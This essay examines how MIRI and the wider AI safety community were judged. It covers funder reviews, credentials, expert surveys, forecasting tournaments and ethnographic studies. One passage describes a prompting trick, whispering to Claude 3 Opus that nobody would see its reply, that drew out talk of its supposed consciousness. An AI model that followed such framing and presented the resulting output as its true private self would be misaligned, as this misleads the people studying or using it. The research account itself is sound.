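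The staff noticed that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. They suggested he might understand the problem better. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and people who find a line of research promising are more likely to keep thinking about it.

They also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem and reluctant to work on it, for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, MIRI had helped cause the lack of endorsements that Karnofsky had once taken as evidence against its ideas.

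### One favourable review and a larger grant, 2017

MIRI had warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky argued that the ideas useful for safe AI would have very simple cores, so a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, since many good ideas look obvious afterwards. But many unimportant ideas do too, so a researcher who predicts indifference in either case can't count it as a success.

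The prediction limits how much the negative reviews prove. Suppose a reviewer would be unimpressed 70 percent of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 90 percent of the time if it hadn't. For someone who started at even odds, an unimpressed review lowers the chance of real progress only from 50 to 44 percent, while an enthusiastic one raises it to 75 percent.

In 2017, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field wrote a very positive review of logical induction, a result that combined the aims of the two papers the outside reviewers had liked least. The combined aim was an ideal reasoner that respects the logical relations between mathematical claims and also learns from patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of the digits of π. Soares had said that neither paper was especially compelling alone and that their value lay in how they related to each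 other. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought MIRI had made a surprising error in submitting such unimpressive papers to a review of its technical quality.

Open Philanthropy (2017) then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. Staff remained sceptical of the research on balance, but now thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. They had also made more AI safety grants by then and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years.

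A single favourable review is less persuasive if the funder has asked many people. If ten reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of admiring work of no value, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will. This objection is relevant because Open Philanthropy had previously failed to find anyone so well regarded who was so excited about MIRI's research. But the new reviewer was judging a different and stronger result, so the earlier reviews weren't tests of the same work.

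### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. They argue that developers train modern AI systems without knowing in detail how they work, so a system can end up with aims that nobody intended. Their main comparison is with natural selection, which shaped people to leave descendants, yet people who understand this still use contraception. Similarly, a superintelligent machine could know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue other aims. They want governments to stop anyone from building such a machine, because it would be able to defeat humanity and the first failure would be fatal.

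Some critics answered this argument directly. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, took the danger of AI seriously but thought the case depended on a sudden leap in ability that the authors hadn't adequately defended. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. The philosopher William MacAskill questioned the comparison with evolution because developers, unlike natural selection, can test a system, look inside it and change its training. The authors reply to both that lessons from machines too weak to take over may not apply to the first one that can. Readers can judge this disagreement without knowing anything about the people involved, since it depends largely on how much weaker systems resemble stronger ones.

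Other reviewers relied more on association. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, compared the book to a Scientology manual. The comparison may describe how the book feels to read and may warn readers about the authors' circle, but it doesn't answer the point about contraception. Adam Becker's review in *The Atlantic* mixed association with criticism of the argument. He complained that the authors had not made a scientific case based on evidence, but his headline called people who warn of AI doom "useful idiots". Their warnings could be correct even if they help AI companies advertise their products.

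Supporters also relied on reputation. The book carried praise from the Nobel laureate economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Thirteen years earlier, Karnofsky had complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, and these were impressive. But Bernanke won his prize for research on banks and financial crises. His praise is good evidence that an intelligent outsider found the book worth reading, but only slight evidence that its claims about training AI are correct. A reviewer who discounts Yudkowsky's views because he has no degree should also discount Bernanke's views on this subject, since he has no formal credentials in AI.

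### When missing credentials count against a claim

An author's lack of credentials matters most when a claim rests on specialised work that the reader can't check. Before anyone outside MIRI had examined the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence", a cautious reader had some reason to distrust it because its authors, as Soares admitted, "aren't natives to this subfield". But once a specialist has checked a proof line by line, the authors' qualifications hardly matter.

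Credentials and achievements also matter when people make claims about their own abilities. In GiveWell's early years, the institute's staff seemed to think they might build a general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, so Karnofsky had good reason to ask what they had built so far. Open Philanthropy's staff were right to worry in 2016 that only one of MIRI's researchers had much hands-on experience with machine learning, because MIRI was about to start a research programme in it.

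Yudkowsky's lack of a degree is much weaker evidence against an argument whose steps readers can check, and it doesn't make the comparison with evolution any better or worse. It might reasonably affect whether a busy person reads the book, since nobody can examine every alarming claim, but a reviewer who has read it has better evidence.

A group can submit parts of its work to specialists even if it can't find anyone qualified to judge its whole theory. No degree covered MIRI's subject, but Open Philanthropy asked logicians about the logic and machine-learning researchers about the machine learning. Astrologers could also object that no degree covers their subject, but astronomers and statisticians can still test some of their claims.

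In 2009, a participant in the LessWrong discussion of the AAAI panel told a critic of the panel that the institute's side, those who believed in an intelligence explosion, had not written up their main arguments in a standard form, submitted them to standard journals, or asked the panellists for their reasons. It looked to him like a status contest in which each side expected the other to approach first. Journals can reject good work that fits no established field, and Soares later said that MIRI's problems were often "an awkward fit for academia". But submitting a paper would have taken little effort given what the institute believed was at stake, and even a rejection would have come with objections to answer.

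## Surveys and forecasts that sort respondents by community

Specialists could check MIRI's proof as soon as it appeared, but nobody could check a predicted date for human-level AI until that date arrived. Researchers could, however, ask members and outsiders for the same dates and probabilities and compare their answers. A difference might mean that one group knew more, or only that people with certain expectations had joined the community. Some of the predicted dates have now passed, so researchers can begin to see whose forecasts were closer.

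### Past predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, asked whether experts predicted AI differently from other people. Both men worked close to the community, Stuart Armstrong at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute. Two Singularity Institute researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s, and 95 of them gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of those predictions to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range.

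Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions from experts and 33 from non-experts. About 34 percent of the experts' predictions and 39 percent of the non-experts' put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. The two concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert on when AI would arrive. If so, a professor's doubts about the Singularity deserved no more weight than an amateur's hopes for it, although the amateur's dates were unlikely to be reliable either.

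The comparison rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction. One possible entry, "expert authority", meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition without further argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated a researcher's hunch could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, I. J. Good and two others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which no one could have made without their published data.

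Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them. The last column below gives median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which covers predictions made since 2000:

| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-AI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
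| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

General-AI researchers, such as Goertzel, are a small minority in a field that mostly works on narrower problems. Their median date was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers' and close to the futurists'. They may have known something the others didn't, but AI Impacts pointed out that the gap could also arise if nobody knew more than anybody else. Suppose every AI student makes an honest but rough guess about when general AI will come. If only the students with early guesses go on to work on it, general-AI researchers will expect it sooner than everyone else, even though none of them has reasoned badly.

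Another result from 2012 did not depend on the misread column. Critics had often compared the Singularity to the Rapture, and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* had proposed a "Maes-Garreau law", by which people predict AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about one in six would have fallen in that window anyway. Some people may well have hoped that AI would save them, but the dates they gave show little sign of it.

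### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) instead sent the same questions to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom avoided words such as "singularity", which might have associated the questionnaire with a particular group, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how likely superintelligence was within 30 years of such a machine, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity.

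| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
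| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The four groups gave dates within ten years of each other but disagreed much more about what would follow. People at the general-AI conferences thought extreme outcomes, both good and bad, were more likely than the most-cited authors did. They gave catastrophe three times the probability, and they gave an "extremely good" result 28 percent, compared with 20 percent from the most-cited authors.

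Müller and Bostrom reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but that average depends on who replied. The two conference groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies, put the chance at about 35 percent. The most-cited authors put it at 21 percent and the Greek researchers at 19 percent. The overall median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, 2040, also matches that of the general-AI group, which was the largest.

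Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and the pair had organised or hosted the general-AI meetings, so people in those groups knew who was running the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of AI's failures.

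To check whether other sceptics had not replied, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents and sent them personal emails pressing for an answer. Three replied. Two of these were from the group of most-cited authors, and both expected AI sooner than the rest of that group, so the check found no sign of missing sceptics. But three is a very small sample, and people who answer after a third reminder may have little in common with those who think the subject is silly.

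Two older polls that Müller and Bostrom describe show a wider gap. In 2006 AI researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the workshop that launched their field. Of 123 voters there, 41 percent said machines would need more than fifty years to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said they never would. Three years later Goertzel and two colleagues polled 21 people at a general-AI conference, and the median date given for AI capable of Nobel-quality research was 2045. The polls asked different questions, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

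### Kruel's interviews for LessWrong

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who had donated to the Singularity Institute, began emailing AI researchers in 2011. He told them he was neither a journalist nor an academic and was writing for "a community blog". He wrote first to Minsky, who never replied. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered, including the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Loosemore. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the interviews to 2011–2013.

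The dates given in interviews followed the same pattern as those in the surveys. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Pei Wang, who was trying to build general AI, and J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book about it, both gave even odds that AI would be as good as humans at science and programming by 2030. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI, gave 2050, though he changed the question to a machine that could do about 80 percent of human jobs. Of the three others interviewed alongside him, Peter Bentley of University College London wished that researchers were on track to create something "as clever as a frog", and the other two said they had no idea.

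Kruel's readers judged the experts as well as their answers. One admired the "sanity level" of Nilsson's reply, and another objected that this seemed to mean only that Nilsson agreed with the Singularity Institute. A third thought that every expert except Nilsson was unaware of Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, so their opinions about danger carried little information. People who don't know an argument haven't rejected it, but this reasoning could easily lead readers to treat an expert's disagreement as proof that the expert hadn't done the reading. Kruel had read Omohundro's paper and still found it unconvincing.

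Readers also debated a question about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no real computer could run. Some hoped the question would show researchers that Kruel was well informed, and one approvingly called it a shibboleth. Another warned that even open-minded machine-learning researchers considered AIXI silly, so mentioning it would mark Kruel as an outsider.

Kruel passed on what seems to be one interviewee's reaction to how readers treated the experts: "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." One reader complained that others showed the experts no charity, especially on technical points where the researchers almost certainly knew more. Researchers who expected this reception had less reason to reply, so the 36 interviews are a poor guide to what the field thought.

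Kruel treated AI much as he treated climate change. He couldn't evaluate the research, so when AI's inventors disagreed with people who called it dangerous, he sided with the inventors. He still took the other side seriously enough to think the institute was doing important work.

### Field's survey and two ways to read it

The complaint that experts hadn't read the arguments was testable. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Of these, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It means the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. (Field's detailed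 results give 77 percent.)

People who knew AI safety ideas were less likely to dismiss the danger. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks were overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in those answers.

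Field suggested that scepticism might come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. On this reading, study makes people worry. It is just as possible that worried people study. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, and that 40 percent of the worried specialise in safety, compared with 5 percent of the rest:

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
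|---|---|---|---|
| Safety specialists | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Everyone else | 60 | 855 | 7% |

The specialists are about seven times as likely to be worried as their colleagues, though nobody has changed their mind.

Persuasion could produce the same table. Suppose that only 66 of the 1,000 are worried at first and that 85 people take up safety for unrelated reasons, such as job openings. About six of the 85 are worried when they start, and 34 more become worried through their studies. That again leaves 40 worried specialists, 45 unworried ones and 60 worried people elsewhere. A survey taken at the end can't distinguish the two histories, and both processes probably happen at once.

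Field also ran a small experiment in which he gave each respondent one of four texts at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is mild evidence against the idea that exposure changes minds, but respondents spent only a few minutes on an excerpt, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text.

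Field's sample also included few safety researchers, the group that mattered most. Their average scores are all exact sevenths (1.57, for example, is 11 divided by 7), which suggests that there were seven of them. Most came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also supported the study. Field acknowledged that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

His test of familiarity partly measured closeness to the community. One of the four terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", was Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, and 77 percent of respondents didn't know it. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name, and 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. The experts didn't know every term in their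 own field either, since 41 percent were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would help more than another single survey, because it would show whether their views changed before or after they studied the subject. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a panel that has begun to do something similar. In 2026, the panel repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 that it had first asked in summer 2025.

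### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts better, which gave them a reason to persuade one another.

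*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. In the lower half of the table, which gives the forecasts for AI, "experts" means the AI specialists. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
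| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of argument.

About 42 percent of the experts (roughly 37 people) said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters (roughly seven). Attending a meetup is a weak tie, but effective altruists had long discussed the dangers of AI, and people with such ties may well have already been more worried about AI.

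The ties could have affected even the median forecasts. In the extreme case, everyone who had attended a meetup would have given a higher risk than everyone who hadn't. The median expert would still have no ties, but would be more worried than about 86 percent of the experts without ties. For the median superforecaster, the equivalent figure would be about 55 percent. So even if people without ties held the same range of views in both groups, the experts' median would be noticeably higher. If the ties made no difference to forecasts, they would explain none of the gap. The 42 percent figure also covers experts on every subject, and the share among AI specialists may have been different.

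#### What had happened by 2025

Three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the clearest surprises were in AI:

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
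| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on all four questions, but still poor. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. On the Olympiad question, the experts scored (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95.

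Multiplying the ratios of the probabilities in the table gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that calculation wrongly treats the four questions as independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four results, so the evidence is closer to one success than to four.

Experts on climate technology were also optimistic. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. If specialists generally expect too much of the technologies they study, that optimism may have happened to make their forecasts about AI more accurate.

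Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

For another question, participants predicted whether Bostrom, a former extropian, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. There was no agreed test, so the organisers needed somebody to settle the question, and Bostrom's standing made him an obvious choice.

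### Dated forecasts against AI in late 2026

Members of the early communities and their critics left some forecasts that are specific enough to check:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Late, at best |
| Singularity Institute | 2001 | Its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
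| Voters at Dartmouth | 2006 | Full human intelligence more than 50 years away (41%) or impossible (41%) | Not yet settled |
| Hall | 2011 | AI would replace scientists and other thinking professions within a decade | Wrong |
| Legg | 2011 | An even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | By 2012 | A computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 | Not yet due |

The community's most confident early forecasts were badly wrong. The Singularity Institute's was off by many years, and the institute never built the AI it had in mind. Vinge left a wider margin, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030. In late 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but no system can yet do the work of most human professions, many of which require a capable body.

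Sceptics have done worse at predicting recent progress. Bentley told Kruel that AI had a long way to go to match a frog. The comparison is hard to judge because a frog can do things that a language model can't, but few people who held that view would have expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance.

AI researchers as a group have a better record than these examples suggest. In 2016, 352 of them made forecasts about 32 AI milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares those forecasts with what happened. Overall, the forecasts looked about right.

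Mainstream researchers' longer-range forecasts were much less stable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The previous survey had put that date at 2060, and such a large shift suggests that the 2060 forecast had little basis. The shift also brought mainstream researchers closer to the dates that general-AI researchers had been giving for years.

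Legg, the former Extropians subscriber who co-founded DeepMind, has perhaps the best claim to foresight. He told TIME that he had first forecast 2028 more than two decades earlier, long before he repeated the date in his interview with Kruel. At the end of 2011 he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learned. No single system had all of these abilities by the end of 2019, though AI reached most of them within a few more years. If human-level AI arrives around 2028, he will deserve credit for keeping to an unfashionable date. But so many members gave dates that one of them would probably look prophetic whenever it arrived.

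A forecast can also give a good date for AI but a poor account of how it would be developed. The Singularity Institute expected a few brilliant programmers to write a program that improved itself, but progress came mainly from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. Outsiders hadn't clearly foreseen this either. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, 48 percent of respondents chose cognitive science, 40 percent neural networks and 36 percent large datasets.

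### Speed and danger

Nilsson thought that once machines could do most human jobs, they had a 90 percent chance of becoming superhuman within five years. He also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01 percent. Some of Kruel's readers found these answers hard to reconcile. One suggested that Nilsson was picturing machines built to do jobs, and that a machine built to fill orders for paperclips need not have the goal of making as many as possible. Whether or not such machines would be safe, this view is about their goals, so the date they arrive cannot confirm or refute it.

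When the Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-term questions, the most accurate were neither consistently more nor less worried about the long-term risks than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and worry were all close to zero. A good record on short-term questions, such as AI test scores, is therefore little help in judging long-term dangers, such as whether people will be able to control a highly capable AI.

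The institute later brought together experts who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and sceptics, mainly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12 percent. They searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

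## Academic studies of the community and the replies to them

Surveys and tournaments can show what members of these communities expect, but not how they came to expect it or why other people began to listen. To study those questions, several scholars attended transhumanist meetings, interviewed people who worked on AI safety, or traced the origins of the communities' ideas. Insiders wrote most of the movement's early history, but outsiders, many of them openly critical, have done most of the academic work, so readers have to allow for a different bias.

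### Fieldwork among transhumanists

James MacFarlane spent 24 months among advocates of human enhancement for his doctoral thesis in sociology at the University of Warwick, *The Techno-centred Imagination* (2018). Because the movement is not based in one place, he used multi-sited ethnography, in which the researcher follows a group or an idea from place to place. He took part in groups' activities and conducted interviews and surveys. The groups included the London Futurists, transhumanist political parties in Britain and the United States, and the Church of Perpetual Life, a Florida congregation for people who hope to live indefinitely.

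MacFarlane wanted to know who the advocates were, how they decided who belonged, and what they believed about politics and existence. Across the sites he found what he calls the "techno-centred imagination", in which people treat technology that does not exist yet as the natural continuation of technology that does. This lets them keep a strictly scientific worldview while hoping for things science cannot yet provide, such as an escape from death. MacFarlane thought transhumanists were only an exaggerated example of attitudes common in modern societies. His account makes sense of a pattern in the membership surveys, where respondents mostly rejected religion but often expected a sudden transformation of the world.

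MacFarlane's ethnography can't show that transhumanists were wrong in their expectations about the future. MacFarlane set out to explain why such visions inspire people "despite criticism and dissuading evidence", which assumes that the evidence is against those visions. An ethnographer visiting the amateur rocket societies of the 1930s would have met enthusiasts who mixed real and imagined machines in much the same way, and some of those enthusiasts lived to see people walk on the Moon.

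*Constituents* (MacFarlane, 2020), a chapter of a later book, describes the members MacFarlane met and the boundaries they drew to restrict access to their groups. He met people who came to meetings or agreed to talk, so his account has the same weakness as a self-selected survey. But he could see how people behaved towards newcomers, which a questionnaire does not record.

In *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (2025), Dayna Jeffrey of York University in Toronto asked whether transhumanist visions had any effect on the people who build technology. Jeffrey interviewed engineers, scientists and innovators as well as transhumanists, and used the sociology of expectations, which studies how predictions affect the present, whether or not they come true. For example, an exciting prediction can attract investors, whose money can pay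 for research that makes the predicted outcome more likely. Jeffrey also argues that transhumanism is flexible enough for people with different aims to work together, but that it fragments too, as Hughes's disputes with the extropians illustrate.

If predictions attract money in this way, funding is poor evidence that a prediction was sound when someone made it. Some investors may have put money into an idea because others had, though an outsider who sees billions of dollars going into it may reasonably conclude that investors have examined it.

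### Religious themes on LessWrong

Critics had compared the Singularity to the Rapture for years, often to dismiss it. The anthropologist Beth Singler examined the likeness more closely. In work on Roko's basilisk, the idea that Yudkowsky banned from LessWrong for five years, Singler treats readers' reactions as "implicit religion", meaning secular commitments that work somewhat like religious ones. Like Pascal's wager, the idea gives a cautious person a reason to obey a powerful being now in case it punishes the disobedient later. Some of the site's readers worried about it, although most were atheists.

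In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) examined the religious imagery in two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic AI model. They looked for its sources in scripture, science fiction, new religious movements and the posts of little-known online communities. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan held both conversations in March 2024. He opened the longer, 43,000-word one by whispering to the model that nobody else would see its answer, a trick that Mikhail Samin had posted on LessWrong. The model then talked at length about its supposed consciousness. In the other conversation, Shanahan called on Maitreya, the future Buddha, and the model replied as Maitreya.

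Shanahan steered the conversations towards these subjects and added a few words to the model's side, so the conversations are weak evidence about how many people think in religious terms. They do show that anyone with the right prompt could draw on ideas and tricks from these communities without joining one.

Shanahan and Singler described their approach as "ontologically neutral" because they studied where beliefs came from without judging whether they were true. Critics who use the religious comparison as a refutation don't separate these two questions. A flood warning resembles the story of Noah, but people still have to check the river to find out whether the warning is true.

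### How AI safety became an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed had known people in these circles since graduate school at Berkeley, and remembered them as close-knit but outside the mainstream. In 2022, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried began giving away large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton wanted to see what effect the money would have. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they started by looking at the fund to find out who did AI safety work. A linked project examined how people who worked on AI alignment did their jobs, according to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy.

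In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", published in *First Monday* in April 2024, Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one epistemic community. They examined four areas where this happened: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

#### Career advice and forums

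The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The job then serves as a credential. A journalist or official looking for an expert opinion sees a researcher at an AI company and may never learn that the group shaped the researcher's views.

Ahmed gave the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as an example of how people found such jobs. It compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness, which it has defined so that they multiply together:

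(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more workers) × (% more workers ÷ extra worker) = good done ÷ extra worker

The third term measures neglect. One more person adds 1 percent to a field of 100 people but only 0.05 percent to a field of 2,000. Ahmed argued that AI safety was no longer neglected. By this formula, if the field grows twentyfold, the value of joining it falls to a twentieth unless the other terms rise. They may well have risen, since more capable AI makes the danger more pressing and gives researchers something to experiment on. But 80,000 Hours would need to show that they have, because it can't rely on the old argument from neglect.

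Some people took part without wanting the label. Ahmed had met people who wore effective altruism merchandise but said they only liked the community. Many seemed to want somewhere to discuss these subjects without stigma. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed were "very earnest", which is relevant to critics' description of the field as a marketing exercise.

#### Forecasts, papers and prizes

Forecasting turns opinions into numbers that journalists and officials can quote. Ahmed pointed out that the community had created its own think tanks and polling organisations, whose figures on how many people feared extinction from AI reached the press and policymakers. A percentage looks more objective than the statement "many of us are worried", even if both express the same worry. Still, forecasts are the part of this culture that outsiders can check most easily, because they can compare a forecast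 with what happened.

The community also gained authority from research, which people posted on web forums and others built on immediately, without waiting for peer review. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a writer who wants to join the Alignment Forum must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on AI alignment professionally isn't enough.

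Money also connected the forums to universities. In an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that the Future Fund had paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. These professors saw the money as just a grant and did not ask what the donor believed. The arrangement gave the community's questions academic credibility, but it also exposed them to people with no prior loyalty to the community, who might have reached answers the community disliked.

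Prize competitions let newcomers without a degree gain recognition quickly, but the sponsor decides which questions are worth answering. In September 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI. Paying critics to disagree is a good practice that few funders follow. But a critic who thought the fund should be asking about wrongful arrests instead of extinction could not enter that argument. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the contest closed.

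#### How much the study proves

If members share teachers, funders and reading lists, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose six respected researchers endorse the same estimate, and each endorsement alone would double the odds that it is right. If they reached their views independently, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, but if five simply trusted the sixth, the odds only double. Ahmed and colleagues gave good reasons to suspect that much of the opinion in AI safety is borrowed, though they did not measure how much.

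The studies also had no comparison group. Most new fields recruit students, give prizes and depend on a few enthusiastic patrons, so these habits alone don't show whether a field is fooling itself or making progress. A study that starts with a fund's recipients will also find a community tied together by funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a community member's data study from 2026, found that government money had overtaken philanthropy around 2023. This shift makes the field less dependent on a few donors, but it also supports Ahmed's view that the community's concerns had spread into public policy.

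Ahmed's opinion of the field was harsher than the study required. On Overthink, Ahmed said that institutions had fallen for "hype" and asked what people who expected a decisive outcome within three to five years (by 2027 to 2029) would say if it didn't come. AI's rapid progress since 2024 has weakened the charge that its abilities were hyped, but that progress is irrelevant to how the community recruits people.

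### How the community responded

The study caused little argument among its subjects. When someone posted its introduction on LessWrong, one reader found the text hard to follow and couldn't identify the main point, and another comment was about the formatting of abstracts.

The people who spoke to Transformer addressed the substance of the criticism more directly, though they weren't responding to Ahmed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences took about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI was "like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said he preferred applicants he already knew because he had to vet everyone else. These are sensible reasons for an individual to stay inside a network, but if everyone acts on them, few outsiders test the network's ideas.

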